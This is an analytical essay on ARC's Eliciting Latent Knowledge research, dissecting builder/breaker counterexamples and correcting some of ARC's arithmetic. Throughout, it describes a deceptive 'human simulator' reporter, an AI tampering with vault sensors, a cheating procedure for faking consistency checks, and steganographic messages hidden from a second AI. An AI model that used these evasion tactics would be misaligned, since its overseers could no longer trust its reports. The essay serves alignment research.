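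The failure on unmatched counts is more relevant to ELK, because under an ontology mismatch the world may do things that the human's model doesn't allow for. If the model gives some sequence of counts a probability of zero, `human_inference` discards everything and has nothing left to rescale. The catch-all categories presumably prevent this, but only if Active can produce every possible sequence of counts.

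The problem with `convert_pattern` matters most. A glider passes through several shapes during its four-step cycle, so a translator that stored only one would miss the glider at the other steps. LifeWiki's large spaceship has a 1,440-step cycle. The translator could store one shape and compute the others from the rules of Life, which would add little to its length.

No single pattern can define Active or Stable, because Stable covers every motionless arrangement of cells. The translator as written therefore cannot answer another of ARC's sample questions, whether cell (50, 23) is Active at step 58. A rule can define such categories. For example, a region is Stable if the next step leaves it unchanged, and this rule is the same length for a region of any size. A spaceship can be defined just as briefly. Neither rule would distinguish one kind of spaceship from another, but both show that a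 translator does not need to contain a list of cells for each human word.

The obvious programming errors are harmless. The more serious problem is that the argument compares the complexity of `convert_pattern` and `human_prior`, but ARC wrote only a name and a comment for each function.

Life also makes the translator's task easier by storing information about each location at that location, so the translator can always find it there. In its discussion of the prize entries, the Alignment Research Center describes a predictor that instead keeps a list of claims in an internal language. Nobody has written out the case of such a predictor, where a fact's position in the list might depend on the order in which the predictor detected things.

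### Comparing answers across many inputs

The robbery example belongs to a different training strategy. Christiano and colleagues propose running the predictor on many inputs and penalising a reporter whose answers are inconsistent. For instance, two worlds might have nearly identical actions and footage, but tampering might be obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that world may be a human simulator.

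Their pseudocode chooses a question with a fixed list of possible answers, samples many situations, and counts how often the reporter gives each answer. A human then judges how implausible the resulting distribution is, and this judgment becomes the penalty. In another harmless slip, one line passes the predictor an undefined variable called `after` where the text calls for the planned action.

The hope is that telling one convincing lie is easier than telling many lies that agree. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions provers with unlimited computing power. Two provers who cannot communicate can convince the verifier of many more true claims than a single prover can, because neither knows what the verifier has asked the other. A reporter that answers each input separately is in a similar position to those two provers.

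### The strange correlations

In the example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft. Over some range of inputs, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that the stolen diamond appears safe. The diamond therefore appears safe about 2% of the time.

Some of the plans have a harmless-looking property, X, such as accessing one memory location repeatedly. The predictor models how this can corrupt the camera, and assigns tampering a 49% probability when X is present. The human can notice X but doesn't think it matters, and still assigns tampering a 1% probability. Both assign a 1% probability to the diamond really being safe. The rest of the calculation assumes X is present.

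The direct translator reports the predictor's view. If tampering and safety are independent, they occur together with probability 0.49 × 0.01, or about 0.5%.

For the human simulator, the calculation has three steps:

1. **How often does the diamond appear safe?** The predictor's figure is 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 0.495, which ARC rounds to 50%.
2. **What does the human infer from safe-looking footage?** The human had expected such footage with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199. After seeing it, the human gives tampering 0.01 / 0.0199, or about 50%, and gives safety the same. For both together, the figure is 0.0001 / 0.0199, or about 0.5%.
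3. **How often does the simulator report each event?** Multiplying by 0.495 gives about 25% for tampering, 25% for safety and 0.25% for both.

ARC's text gives the last figure as 0.5%. A footnote explains that the 25% for tampering is the human's 50% multiplied by the predictor's 50%. The figure for both events needs the same multiplication, which ARC seems to have left out.

| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator (ARC's figures) | Human simulator (recomputed) |
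|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% | 24.9% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% | 24.9% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% | 6.2% |
| Correlation | 0 | −0.31 | −0.32 |

The mistake slightly understates ARC's point. The simulator reports tampering and safety together far less often than independence would imply, because either one alone is enough to explain the safe-looking footage to the human.

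The calculation also supports a general rule. Let q be the predictor's probability that the diamond appears safe, and r the human's. Let a and b be the probabilities of tampering and of safety that the human infers from safe-looking footage. If the human considers the two events independent beforehand, the covariance of the simulator's answers, which has the same sign as their correlation, is

a × b × q × (r − q)

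The answers are therefore negatively correlated when the predictor predicts safe-looking footage more often than the human does, and positively correlated in the opposite case. In another footnote, ARC states this rule without deriving it and suggests penalising whichever sign of correlation one would expect from a human simulator.

A third footnote is wrong to claim that the human simulator will always show the stronger negative correlation whenever the predictor assigns safe-looking footage a higher probability than the human does. The claim is meant to hold even though the two events might not be independent, since the vault may have the resources for only one of them. It does hold with ARC's figures: if tampering and safety never occur together, the direct translator's correlation is −0.10 and the simulator's is still −0.32. But suppose the predictor assigns each event a probability of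 30% and rules out both occurring together, while the human assigns each 10% and considers them independent. The probability of safe-looking footage is then 60% for the predictor and 19% for the human. The direct translator's correlation is −0.43 and the simulator's is −0.32, so a penalty on negative correlation would be larger for the direct translator.

The comparison also has to include cases where the diamond visibly disappears. If evaluators with ARC's original figures looked only at safe-looking footage, the direct translator would have a correlation of −0.71 and the simulator −0.99, since at least one of the two explanations must then be true. Suitable inputs are scarce. Tampering happens on 1% of all inputs and on 49% of those with X, so X can be present on at most about 2% of inputs. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a practical method would need a better way to find such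 inputs than random sampling.

### How a bad reporter could fake the correlations

A bad reporter can respond by adjusting its answers. Christiano and colleagues sketch the procedure:

1. Start with the human simulator's probabilities for the current input.
2. Find a property X of the input and two events whose reported correlation, given X, would look suspicious.
3. Work out whether a human simulator would make that correlation too high or too low.
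4. Shift the answers in the other direction, without changing anything the human can observe.
5. Repeat for other properties and events until the penalty is low enough.

ARC's figures let us calculate what the fourth step requires. The diamond appears safe on 49.5% of inputs with X. To make tampering and safety look independent while reporting them equally often, the reporter needs to report each on 28.9% of these inputs and both on 8.4%. It can do this by answering "both" on about one in six safe-looking inputs, compared with one in 200 for an ordinary human simulator. This removes the correlation, but the reporter still reports that the diamond is safe on 28.9% of inputs with X, when the true figure is 1%.

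This shows that a dishonest reporter can pass one check. A real penalty would involve many properties and events, and an adjustment that fixes one correlation could break another. The adjusted answers would also have to look plausible individually. Christiano and colleagues therefore call their procedure a rough sketch. They say that before concluding that the strategy fails, one would want to write out both the consistency checks and the cheating algorithm precisely and then verify that the algorithm achieves a low loss, but they did not take either step.

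They have a more general reason to think some form of cheating is always possible. If consistency checks were enough to establish the truth, people would not need to prefer simple explanations that have worked in the past. In practice, people seem to need that preference to choose between consistent stories.

Cheating must also take less computation than honesty, or a time penalty would still favour the direct translator. Most of the procedure uses only the human's model, but the third step requires knowing where the human is wrong, which could mean running the predictor on many inputs. To avoid this, ARC uses an intermediate model that is slightly better than the human's and far smaller than the predictor. If the human's Bayes net has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. A million uses of the intermediate model would then take about 1/500,000 of the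 computation needed for one pass through the predictor. ARC doesn't show that such a model would exist or that it would find the right errors, and the breaker chose these sizes. Christiano and colleagues describe their case against consistency checks as "very far from watertight".

The checks themselves may also be flawed. According to a footnote, the cheating reporter could look more consistent than an honest one, because the human's beliefs contain systematic errors that an honest reporter contradicts. The authors have very little idea whether this rules out the approach.

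Consistency checks came up again in the 2022 contest, where some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI and using the checks to stop the reporter from hiding messages in them. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could hide messages in facts that the footage leaves open, such as events on the far side of the moon, or even in whether anyone tampered with the camera. It called this a substantive additional pessimistic assumption, and gave prizes to proposals that forced it to make that assumption.

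### Later attempts

A year after its main report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) returned to the Game of Life with a different approach in *Finding gliders in the game of life*. In its example, scientists who don't know the rules have two sensors 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were independent, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of time steps, but this happens on 0.01%. The scientists suspect that something travels between the sensors, and they train a model that reproduces the correlation.

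The method is to look inside the model for an explanation of the correlation. A grid that starts with 10% of its cells alive has about a 0.004% chance of containing a glider at any given cell, and a glider that passes the first sensor without hitting anything reaches the second 100 steps later. To decide whether a glider caused a new pair of signals, one checks whether these events took place in the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the same test to the vault by checking whether the model predicts a safe-looking diamond for the normal reason.

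This version drops the large objects and the comparison of complexity, so it neither strengthens nor weakens the scaling argument. It is also only a calculation on paper. ARC admits that it cannot properly evaluate one of its central proposals, which is meant to recognise gliders that arise in unusual ways, because it has no formal account of the explanations involved.

No run of either the original Life example or the robbery appears to have been published. Even after repairs, the Life code would be hard to run because it goes through every possible history. A computer can list the about 34 million starting states of a 5 by 5 grid, but a 50 by 50 grid has 2²⁵⁰⁰. The scaling argument requires objects of thousands of cells, which would not fit on any grid the code could handle, so a test would need approximate inference as well as the missing functions. The robbery would be easier to simulate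 because all its probabilities are given, but someone would still have to choose the full set of consistency checks and build a reporter that passes them.

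## How can a breaker's assumptions favour failure?

Even when the code and arithmetic are correct, the breaker chooses the world in which a strategy has to work, including the model sizes that made cheating easy in the robbery example. The burden of proof also favours the breaker. Choices like these can decide the outcome of a round before anyone compares the two reporters.

### Who has to prove what

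If a bad reporter imitates what humans believe, the builder may try to teach the humans everything the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI assistants that speed up "doing science", their loose name for all the ways people improve their understanding of the world. A better-informed operator could then stage attacks that an ordinary observer would miss, and label them correctly.

The breaker replies that this might take too many resources. Gradient descent can adopt any change that improves predictions, whereas people have to understand the changes they make. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the intuition with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A future version might take far fewer resources to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Because a solution to ELK is allowed only slightly more resources than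 ordinary training, these could run out before the humans caught up. The reporter could then imitate the best-informed humans possible within that limit, and miss any tampering that depends on something those humans never learned.

To refute this, the builder would have to show that people doing science could learn anything gradient descent can learn, with similar resources. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues accept that such an argument would be a valid move, but they do not see how the builder would make it. They also do not see how to catch a breaker in a contradiction if the breaker answers "no" whenever the builder asks whether humans could learn some feature of the world by doing X.

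The breaker can't lose this exchange, because nobody has said what the feature is. Whatever method the builder names, the breaker can reply that it wouldn't find the feature without contradicting anything they said earlier. But the breaker's own claim, that no feasible form of human inquiry would discover the feature, is just as hard to prove. Proving that no efficient method exists is notoriously difficult even for well-defined mathematical problems. Since neither side can settle the question, the result depends on which side wins when a question stays open.

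The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the breaker an advantage by requiring the builder to show that a worry is impossible. It states this rule in *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a post about ideas that the 2021 report had not covered. ARC claims only that the failures in the post are possible. It says that finding the most probable failures and estimating their probability would be interesting, but does not attempt it.

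The asymmetry is deliberate and follows from the worst-case standard in *My research methodology*. If nobody knows whether science can keep up with gradient descent, a method that relies on science keeping up does not meet this standard, and the breaker is right to object. But the objection shows only that nobody has ruled out a failure, whereas the word "counterexample" suggests that there is a possible world in which the method fails.

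### Held-out sensors

One idea in the post is to install extra sensors, such as cameras, microphones or seismographs, without training the predictor to forecast their readings. Humans see these readings before answering questions, so they may notice tampering that the original camera missed. A reporter that simulates someone watching only the original camera would then give wrong answers in training.

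The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worries that training would produce a better human simulator, which predicts the readings of all the sensors and works out what a human would conclude from them. The AI might notice the extra sensors, or guess their positions from the owner's past behaviour. When in doubt, it could predict what a sensor would show and imagine that the human had seen it. ARC argues only that the new simulator may need to do little more work than the old one.

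The builder could instead choose sensors at random and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. Humans could then see predicted readings for many sensors that nobody has installed. But developers can collect training data only from real sensors. If someone enters a description of a sensor that does not exist, the model might infer that something strange has happened and base its prediction on that.

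ARC also imagines tampering that no sensor could reveal. The vault's AI secretly builds an army of tiny machines that replace every object in the room with a copy. If someone broke an egg, the machines would simulate the cracking sound and quickly make a yolk. This is a counterexample only if the humans also noticed nothing suspicious about the actions that created the army. Here ARC writes that the burden of proof is on the builder.

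To meet that burden, the builder would have to show that such machines are impossible, or that building them always leaves a sign humans can recognise. ARC also gives a more realistic version, in which the AI searches for sensors and tampers with each one it finds. The builder can challenge this version with practical questions, such as how the AI finds a well-hidden microphone. Someone designing a real vault would learn more from the answers, but they would not help the builder much in the game, because the breaker could return to the example of the tiny machines.

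### The cost of undoing the tampering

In another proposal, a second AI afterwards designs an experiment to show that the sensors no longer work properly, perhaps by explaining how to build an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty. But this AI could tamper with the equipment and produce suspicious results in a safe room.

The builder may hope that exposing existing tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. Developers could then find the shortest sequence of actions that leads to suspicious results and treat a short sequence as a warning.

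ARC replies with an example in which an AI spends 10N + 100 steps tampering, and undoing the work to reveal the problem takes N steps. A simple attempt of 200 steps takes 10 to undo, so the test catches it. An attempt of 1,100 steps takes 100 to undo. According to ARC, this is more than it would take to tamper from scratch, so the heavily tampered room looks less suspicious than a normal one.

These numbers do not support the conclusion. By ARC's formula, tampering takes at least 100 steps, even when N is zero. The 1,100-step attempt only equals this minimum, and the reversal requires N above 100.

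| Steps spent tampering | Steps to undo it (N) | Minimum steps to tamper with an untouched room | Room that looks more suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 100 | Tampered |
| 1,100 | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 2,100 | 200 | 100 | Untouched |

If ARC's 200-step attempt is the quickest available, it takes 200 steps to produce suspicious results from an untouched room, or 210 if the results appear only after the AI has undone its work. The reversal then requires more than 2,100 or 2,200 steps of tampering.

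The argument still holds after the correction, because the time needed to undo tampering grows without limit while the figure for an untouched room stays fixed. Even the 1,100-step attempt defeats the test, although it does not reverse the ranking. To avoid false alarms in untouched rooms, developers must set the alarm to go off only when suspicious results take fewer than 100 steps, so a room that needs exactly 100 will not trigger it.

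The counterexample depends on growth without limit. If the developers allow only plans of up to 1,000 steps, undoing the tampering takes at most 90 steps, and an alarm set at 95 steps catches every case. The breaker can restore the counterexample by changing the formula to N + 100, under which a 1,000-step attempt takes 900 steps to undo. ARC did not derive its formula from a model of tampering, so the builder has no grounds for preferring one formula to the other.

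### Quantities without an upper limit

The reply to the complexity penalty also assumes unlimited growth, because it works only if translation keeps getting harder as the predictor grows while the human's Bayes net stays the same size.

The Alignment Research Center's contest rules state a version of this condition for computing time, in which the predictor's net is arbitrarily large and individual concepts in the human's net depend on a constant fraction of the predictor's net. If finding the diamond meant checking one node in every hundred, a predictor a thousand times larger would take a thousand times longer to search. The predictor's size would hardly matter if the reporter could use an index to go straight to a few nodes.

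The human's net might grow with the predictor. ARC defines it as everything people understand after AI assistants have helped them as much as the budget allows. That budget depends on the cost of training the predictor, so a larger predictor should bring more help for the humans. Christiano and colleagues would ideally like a solution's extra cost to grow more slowly than the cost of the original training, which would let the gap between the predictor and human understanding widen. But the breaker still has to assume that human understanding keeps falling further behind.

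A penalty on computation time is harder for the breaker to defeat, because the human simulator's computation time can grow as well as the direct translator's. The human simulator has to do inference in the human's net to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues reply that if the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, almost any question might require looking at many of them.

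Suppose, with invented figures, that the translator needs 10¹¹ operations to read 1% of those nodes, while the simulator needs 10¹⁰ for inference. The penalty then favours the simulator because it is faster. But the amount of inference needed is not fixed. If the inference needed to answer the training questions correctly took 10¹² operations, the translator would be faster. The breaker could make the predictor even larger, but a larger predictor may also have solved harder problems to make its forecasts. The direct translator can reuse those solutions without recomputing them, so its advantage may grow as well.

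The breaker must therefore also assume that inference in the human's net is not too hard on the training questions. Encrypted messages would not help the builder, because both reporters might fail on them. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer from the footage but whose answers the predictor has already computed to make its predictions.

Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that someone will find a way to produce questions that require hard inference, and they write that this counterexample leaves "much more hope" than all the previous ones. The contest rules likewise allow that the designer of an algorithm might find a trick for generating such questions, even though human questioners can't think of them.

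They would also be satisfied if translation saved so much time that the best reporter used it internally, even if that reporter sometimes gave dishonest answers. They think this would solve the hardest part of the problem, and that developers might then find a way to extract the translator.

### One premise in many counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center's account of the 2022 contest results contains about twenty replies to different proposals and their variants. Six of these replies explicitly assume that human simulation is simpler than direct translation, and four of the six also assume that it is faster.

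| Proposal | Bad reporter | Assumed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | Uses the state as a source of random numbers | Simpler and faster |
| Penalise reporters that would help to predict human behaviour | Human simulator with disguised workings | Simpler and faster |
| Train on a series of ever better evaluators | Imitates a later evaluator who still misses some tampering | Simpler and faster |
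| Hide parts of the input | Gives the best answer it can despite the missing parts, as a human simulator would | Simpler and faster |
| Penalise reporters that could easily adapt to many predictors | Disguised reporter that works only with the right predictor | Simpler |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually more complex predictors | Adds a human simulator when the predictor starts to reason in a new way | Simpler |

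The first row shows how the premise works. The human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage and actions are the same, so the builder rewards answers that vary with the predictor's state. The bad reporter then uses the numbers in that state as a source of randomness to pick one of the worlds that a human would consider compatible with the footage, and answers as if that world were real. Its answers now vary as much as the builder wants, but they have nothing to do with where the diamond is.

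This reporter is somewhat more complex or slower than an ordinary human simulator. The breaker can offset this by assuming that human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, and can assume a larger gap if the next proposal makes cheating more complex or slower.

These six replies are therefore not independent evidence that ELK is hard. All six would lose their support if human simulation turned out not to be simpler than translation, and four would lose it if human simulation turned out not to be faster. Christiano and colleagues found the claim about speed hardest to defend.

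ARC is open about these assumptions. It words several of its replies as conditionals, and it had told entrants to assume these gaps. The replies are reasonable answers to the entries, but they show only that a proposal doesn't remove the assumed difficulty, not that the difficulty is real.

The burden of proof also affects some of ARC's other replies. For example, many entrants suggested using AI assistants to produce better labels. ARC answered that the reporter might imitate humans who have the best AI help imaginable. It conceded that such a reporter might be too slow or complex, or might even answer every question correctly, but said that showing this would take a new argument.

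### Assumptions added during the contest

A proposal won at least $5,000 if the breaker would have to specify something new about the test case to defeat it. The Alignment Research Center also reserved the right to post new counterexamples under the announcement, and later entries had to survive those too. The breaker's list of assumptions could therefore grow during the contest, unless an entrant showed that some of them were impossible or inconsistent.

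For example, entrants suggested rewarding the reporter for answers that are useful to a second AI rather than for variety, since random answers can satisfy a reward for variety. In the most common version, the second AI tries to guess the predictor's internal activations, and the reporter earns a reward if its answers help. The second AI has limited computing power, so it can't easily extract anything from answers that merely look random.

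The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that the reporter could use steganography, hiding a message inside something innocent-looking. It could vary the wording of its answers, or give arbitrary answers to questions that humans can't judge. For 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions of this kind, each with a 90% chance that the true answer is "yes", honest answers would carry about 469 bits of information, while a code that used "yes" and "no" equally often could carry 1,000. The second AI might therefore learn more from the code than from the truth. ARC thinks such channels are essentially always available, so it gave proposals that failed in this way only honourable mentions.

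Better proposals required the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another, and either removed the information in their wording or limited the reporter to a few possible answers. The reporter must then hide its message in its choice of a complete, coherent world that fits the footage. ARC concedes that this may take too much computation, but uses as counterexamples the cases it can imagine in which it would not. ARC called this assumption substantive and pessimistic.

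Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant called "P", won prizes for proposals to compress the predictor's state. In one version, a model shortens the state so that the reporter can still answer a large set of questions but nobody can reconstruct the footage from it. The hope is that a reporter with less information about the footage will be less able to work out what a human would believe.

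ARC's bad compressor works as follows:

1. It simulates the human and works out how probable the human would consider each combination of answers.
2. It gives each combination a code, with shorter codes for more probable combinations.
3. It passes on the code for one combination, from which the reporter reads off its answers.

The result is shorter than anything a direct translator could use, because it discards whatever means nothing to humans. It also reproduces the human's mistakes. The first step is the difficult one, since even 100 yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of answers. ARC says it is unclear whether this counterexample is computationally feasible, and that the proposal does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. In some settings the best code can be approximated with little computation, but ARC calls relying on this a further pessimistic assumption.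 It expects that in practice the best compressor would translate honestly in some places and imitate humans in others.

ARC also added an assumption when arguing against a proposal to train a series of reporters for gradually more complex predictors. Under this proposal, an honest reporter for a simple predictor should need only small changes to work with the next one. ARC answers that the predictor might start to reason in a new way, such as about gliders as well as cells in the Game of Life, and an honest reporter would then need a new translator all at once. The builder might hope that the predictor learns to convert between its two ways of reasoning, since the reporter could use the conversion. ARC responds that it seems easy to also assume that the predictor would gain more by improving the new way of reasoning instead.

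ARC names these assumptions and paid prizes for proposals that forced the breaker to make them, so readers can tell which ideas failed for old reasons and which required the breaker to assume more. The distinction is not always clear, and ARC says it made many fuzzy judgment calls. It described the counterexample to one family of entries as technically new but with the same structure as an old one. The prizes also do not measure how improbable the new assumptions are.

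*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes a version of the game that takes probability into account. The breaker attacks the builder's assumptions with plausible counterexamples, and the players ask whether a counterexample makes an assumption less probable than the builder can accept. An improbable counterexample may still count if it suggests many others that are together too probable to dismiss. ARC's steganography example might be strong under this rule, since footage leaves many facts undetermined and a reporter could use any of them. The compression example would be weaker until someone described a realistic case in which the compressor could run.

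### One world or many?

The breaker's successes could support either of two claims:

- For every strategy, there is a world in which it fails.
- There is a world in which every strategy fails.

The second claim is much stronger, but defeating strategies one at a time in different worlds supports only the first.

Suppose strategy A produces an honest reporter unless translation is very complex, and strategy B produces one unless inference in the human's net is easy, so each strategy has a counterexample. In one world, translation is very complex but inference is hard. In another, translation is simple but inference is easy. A developer who uses both strategies will get one honest reporter in either world, but won't know which one it is. If the developer rejects a plan whenever either reporter's answers indicate tampering, both worlds are safe.

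Christiano and colleagues similarly recommend, for practical use, training a variety of reporters and considering an action problematic if any of them reports tampering. This works because a human simulator usually fails by reporting that all is well. They warn that it would stop working if developers rewarded reporters for being alarming or simply for differing from one another.

The builder can also propose the combination of A and B as a single strategy. To defeat it, the breaker has to find one world in which both fail. The builder can do the same with any finite list of strategies that can be combined in this way, forcing the breaker to defend the stronger claim that they all fail in the same world.

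Some of the worlds described by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) seem to be counterexamples to only one proposal. One proposal would detect hidden tampering by its resemblance to visible tampering. An AI that makes the camera show a normal room must specify the picture, and a small change to its actions might make the camera show something impossible. ARC's counterexample is an AI that first installs a device to cut the power to its own motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, chosen in advance. Changing action 34,279 would stop the AI before it had tampered with anything, so there is no similar case of visible tampering to find. But nothing about this device makes translation complex or inference easy, so a penalty on complexity or computation time might still work.

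Christiano and colleagues hope the game will end either with a solution or with a single test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. In 2021 they did not think anyone had produced a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty. They were no longer sure that such a difficulty existed, and several of their techniques seemed able to handle the simplest version of the human simulator.

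The contest rules come closer to the stronger claim. The Alignment Research Center asked for proposals that would work in a situation with all of its listed features at once, including no recognisable similarity between hidden and visible tampering. It did not show that one situation could have all these features, and entrants who thought some of them were inconsistent had to argue for this themselves.

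### Can one predictor have every feature?

ARC says that the human's Bayes net is simpler than the predictor's, and also that the predictor's net has a short description that is simpler than the human's net. These features seem contradictory, but both can be true if the first is about the number of nodes and the second is about the length of the rules that generate them. For example, the predictor's net could apply a few physical laws at a vast number of points.

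The breaker needs the short description to defeat a penalty on reporters that work with many predictors, because the bad reporter must contain a copy of the right predictor. ARC adds that the gap between this description and the human's net can be arbitrarily large.

It is harder to reconcile this gap with the requirement that the model understands the question. A predictor that can forecast how humans would answer questions about the terms contains a great deal of information about what humans believe. In principle, anyone who had its description could find the humans in its forecasts, ask them questions and reconstruct their picture of the world. Roughly,

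length of the human's model ≤ length of the predictor + length of the instructions for finding and questioning the humans

The predictor's description can therefore be shorter than the human's model by at most the length of those instructions. An arbitrarily large gap would require arbitrarily long instructions.

Christiano and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. A good predictor has to know which arrangements of atoms are likely to be people, and this includes everything it knows about human psychology. They reply that this does not affect the comparison between the two reporters, because both fully describe how humans answer questions and so help equally to describe the human part of the predictor. The result depends on the rest of the predictor. They add that the predictor might start from simpler conditions from which humans evolve. They are quite sceptical that the builder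 can exploit the problem, but they do not consider the question completely settled.

If they are right, the breaker needs only the weaker assumption that the predictor, apart from the humans, has a short description compared with the difference in complexity between the two reporters. But translation must still be very complex, and in their concrete example, the Game of Life, a short description of the predictor also allows short descriptions of common patterns.

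Some contest replies use a different kind of predictor, which stores its knowledge as a list of sentences. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses it against a proposal to penalise reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. Adding the word "not" to a sentence changes the list only a little but may reverse the sentence's meaning, so an honest reporter's answers have to change a lot. The contest rules mention that such a predictor might also have a short description if it relied on a few widely applicable rules of thumb. ARC does not give a worked example that combines the list of sentences with all the other features.

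### Assumptions that help the builder

Christiano and colleagues also favour the builder by assuming that labels are error-free and that AI assistants do science effectively and report their results honestly, although they say there may be no safe way to train such assistants. They make similarly favourable assumptions about imitative generalisation, a speculative method that searches for the changes to the human's picture of the world that most improve its predictions. They object that the best picture for prediction might not contain familiar concepts such as "diamond", in which case humans could not use it to label the training data.

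Granting so much, including perfect labels and honest assistants, makes this reply stronger, because fixing the assistants or the search method would not answer it. But these concessions do not support the breaker's own assumptions. For example, they do not make it more likely that a predictor could have a short description and still be very hard to translate.

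## Could training produce the bad reporter that is described?

Even if the builder accepts every assumption about the predictor, the breaker still has to explain how the developers would end up with the bad reporter. The breaker could be making any of four claims:

1. The network can represent the bad reporter, meaning that some setting of its parameters computes it.
2. The bad reporter scores as well as the direct translator on the training data.
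3. Once penalties are included, the bad reporter has the best score of all.
4. Gradient descent reaches the bad reporter from a normal start, such as small random parameters.

ARC's usual story establishes the first claim if the network is large enough, and the second if the labels contain no errors. A comparison of the two reporters' penalties supports the third claim, but the fourth remains open. Christiano and colleagues write of the two reporters that fit the baseline's training data, "It's not obvious which one gradient descent would find."

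Training does not always find the best-scoring reporter. Suppose someone labels each input by applying a cipher with a secret 128-bit key. A network that contained the key would be simple and would get every label right. But if gradient descent could find that network from the examples, it would have broken the cipher, which cryptographers believe no efficient method can do. Gradient descent can also stop at a reporter with a mediocre score if every small change would make the score worse. A breaker may therefore be right about the penalties and wrong about training, or the reverse.

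The ordinary human simulator is unlikely to be as hard to find as a secret key. Language models learn by gradient descent to imitate human answers, so training can clearly produce some approximation of a human simulator. It is less clear when training would produce one instead of an honest reporter that fits the same labels.

### Many perfect solutions

Learning theorists often call this kind of inductive bias *implicit regularisation*. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it comes from the training algorithm, the starting point, how the model stores its parameters and the path training takes. It can exist without an explicit penalty and does not guarantee good answers on new inputs.

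A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the effect. The model answers an input (p, q) with ap + bq, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the correct answer 5. Any weights with a + 2b = 5 fit this example perfectly. The table shows the weights that gradient descent reaches if its steps are very small.

| How the model stores its weights | Starting weights (a, b) | Weights after training | Answer to the new input (1, 0) |
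|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Directly | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 |
| As squares of its parameters | (0.001, 0.001) | (0.05, 2.48) | 0.05 |

All three models answer the training question correctly, but their answers to the new one differ. In the first two rows, training adds twice as much to b as to a. In the third row, it multiplies the weights instead, so b soon becomes much larger than a.

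Researchers can work out the preference exactly only for models not much more complicated than these, and a reporter that reads the state of a large predictor is far more complicated. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) covers deeper relatives of the model in the third row. The starting point determines which solution training selects when the steps are infinitely small, but with steps of a realistic size the result also depends on the step size and the whole course of training. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a complete answer for certain networks with one or two neurons, which end up very close to, but not exactly at, the solution with the smallest weights.

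The breaker could avoid these details if the path of training hardly mattered. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the volume hypothesis, which holds that, apart from the loss, what training produces depends mainly on how much of parameter space each kind of network occupies. If so, the breaker would only have to show that human simulators occupy more of that space than direct translators do.

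*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the hypothesis holds in some cases and fails in others for matrix factorisation, a simple model that theorists often use in place of a full neural network. It fails when the network is wide enough compared with its depth, and holds when the network is deep enough compared with its width. Whether the breaker may ignore the path can therefore depend on the network's shape.

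### How much does a shorter description help?

Many researchers think that networks favour simple functions. In its summary of this work, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports that common network designs give complex functions an exponentially smaller share of the parameter space. As an idealisation, suppose that each extra bit of description halves a function's share. If the direct translator takes T bits to describe and the human simulator takes S bits, the odds in favour of the simulator before training are

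2^(T − S) to 1

A simulator that is 10 bits shorter has odds of 1,024 to 1. If both reporters take about 10,000 bits and the simulator is 1% shorter, the difference is 100 bits and the odds are about 10³⁰ to 1.

The outcome is extremely sensitive to the length estimates, even though these odds make it look almost certain. If the breaker has misjudged the translator's length by 2%, the odds may be just as extreme in the other direction. Writing both reporters in a different programming language could easily change the gap by 100 bits. Since nobody can measure either length to within 1%, the calculation doesn't justify much confidence that training would produce either reporter.

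Description length may also not be the right measure. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the usual argument is to identify a preference for small weights or smooth functions and then interpret it as a preference for simplicity, but a short description does not guarantee small weights.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested a version of the idea that is closer to what networks do. In their theory, training on N labels selects the model with the lowest value of

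length of the model + N × extra bits needed per label

where the extra bits measure how badly the model predicts the labels. They trained small networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Besides the shape of the digit, each image contained two other clues, a colour and a pattern of dots in the margin. The theory predicted how much data it would take for the networks to switch from one clue to another, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed switching points.

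Marty and colleagues estimated a model's length by measuring how quickly a network learned to use the relevant clue. "Simple" therefore meant "quick to learn", which is close to what the breaker needs to know about gradient descent. When two reporters fit the labels equally well, the second term is the same for both, so the theory predicts that training will select the one that a network learns from fewer examples. ARC's story includes no estimate of how many examples it would take to learn either reporter.

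### Mistakes that only the simulator copies

Label errors can outweigh a difference in length, because the human simulator reproduces them while the direct translator loses points for answering correctly. A commenter on Christiano's post *a problem and three ideas* concludes that the two policies have to score exactly equally. Only predictable errors favor the human simulator, since neither reporter can predict a random slip such as pressing the wrong key.

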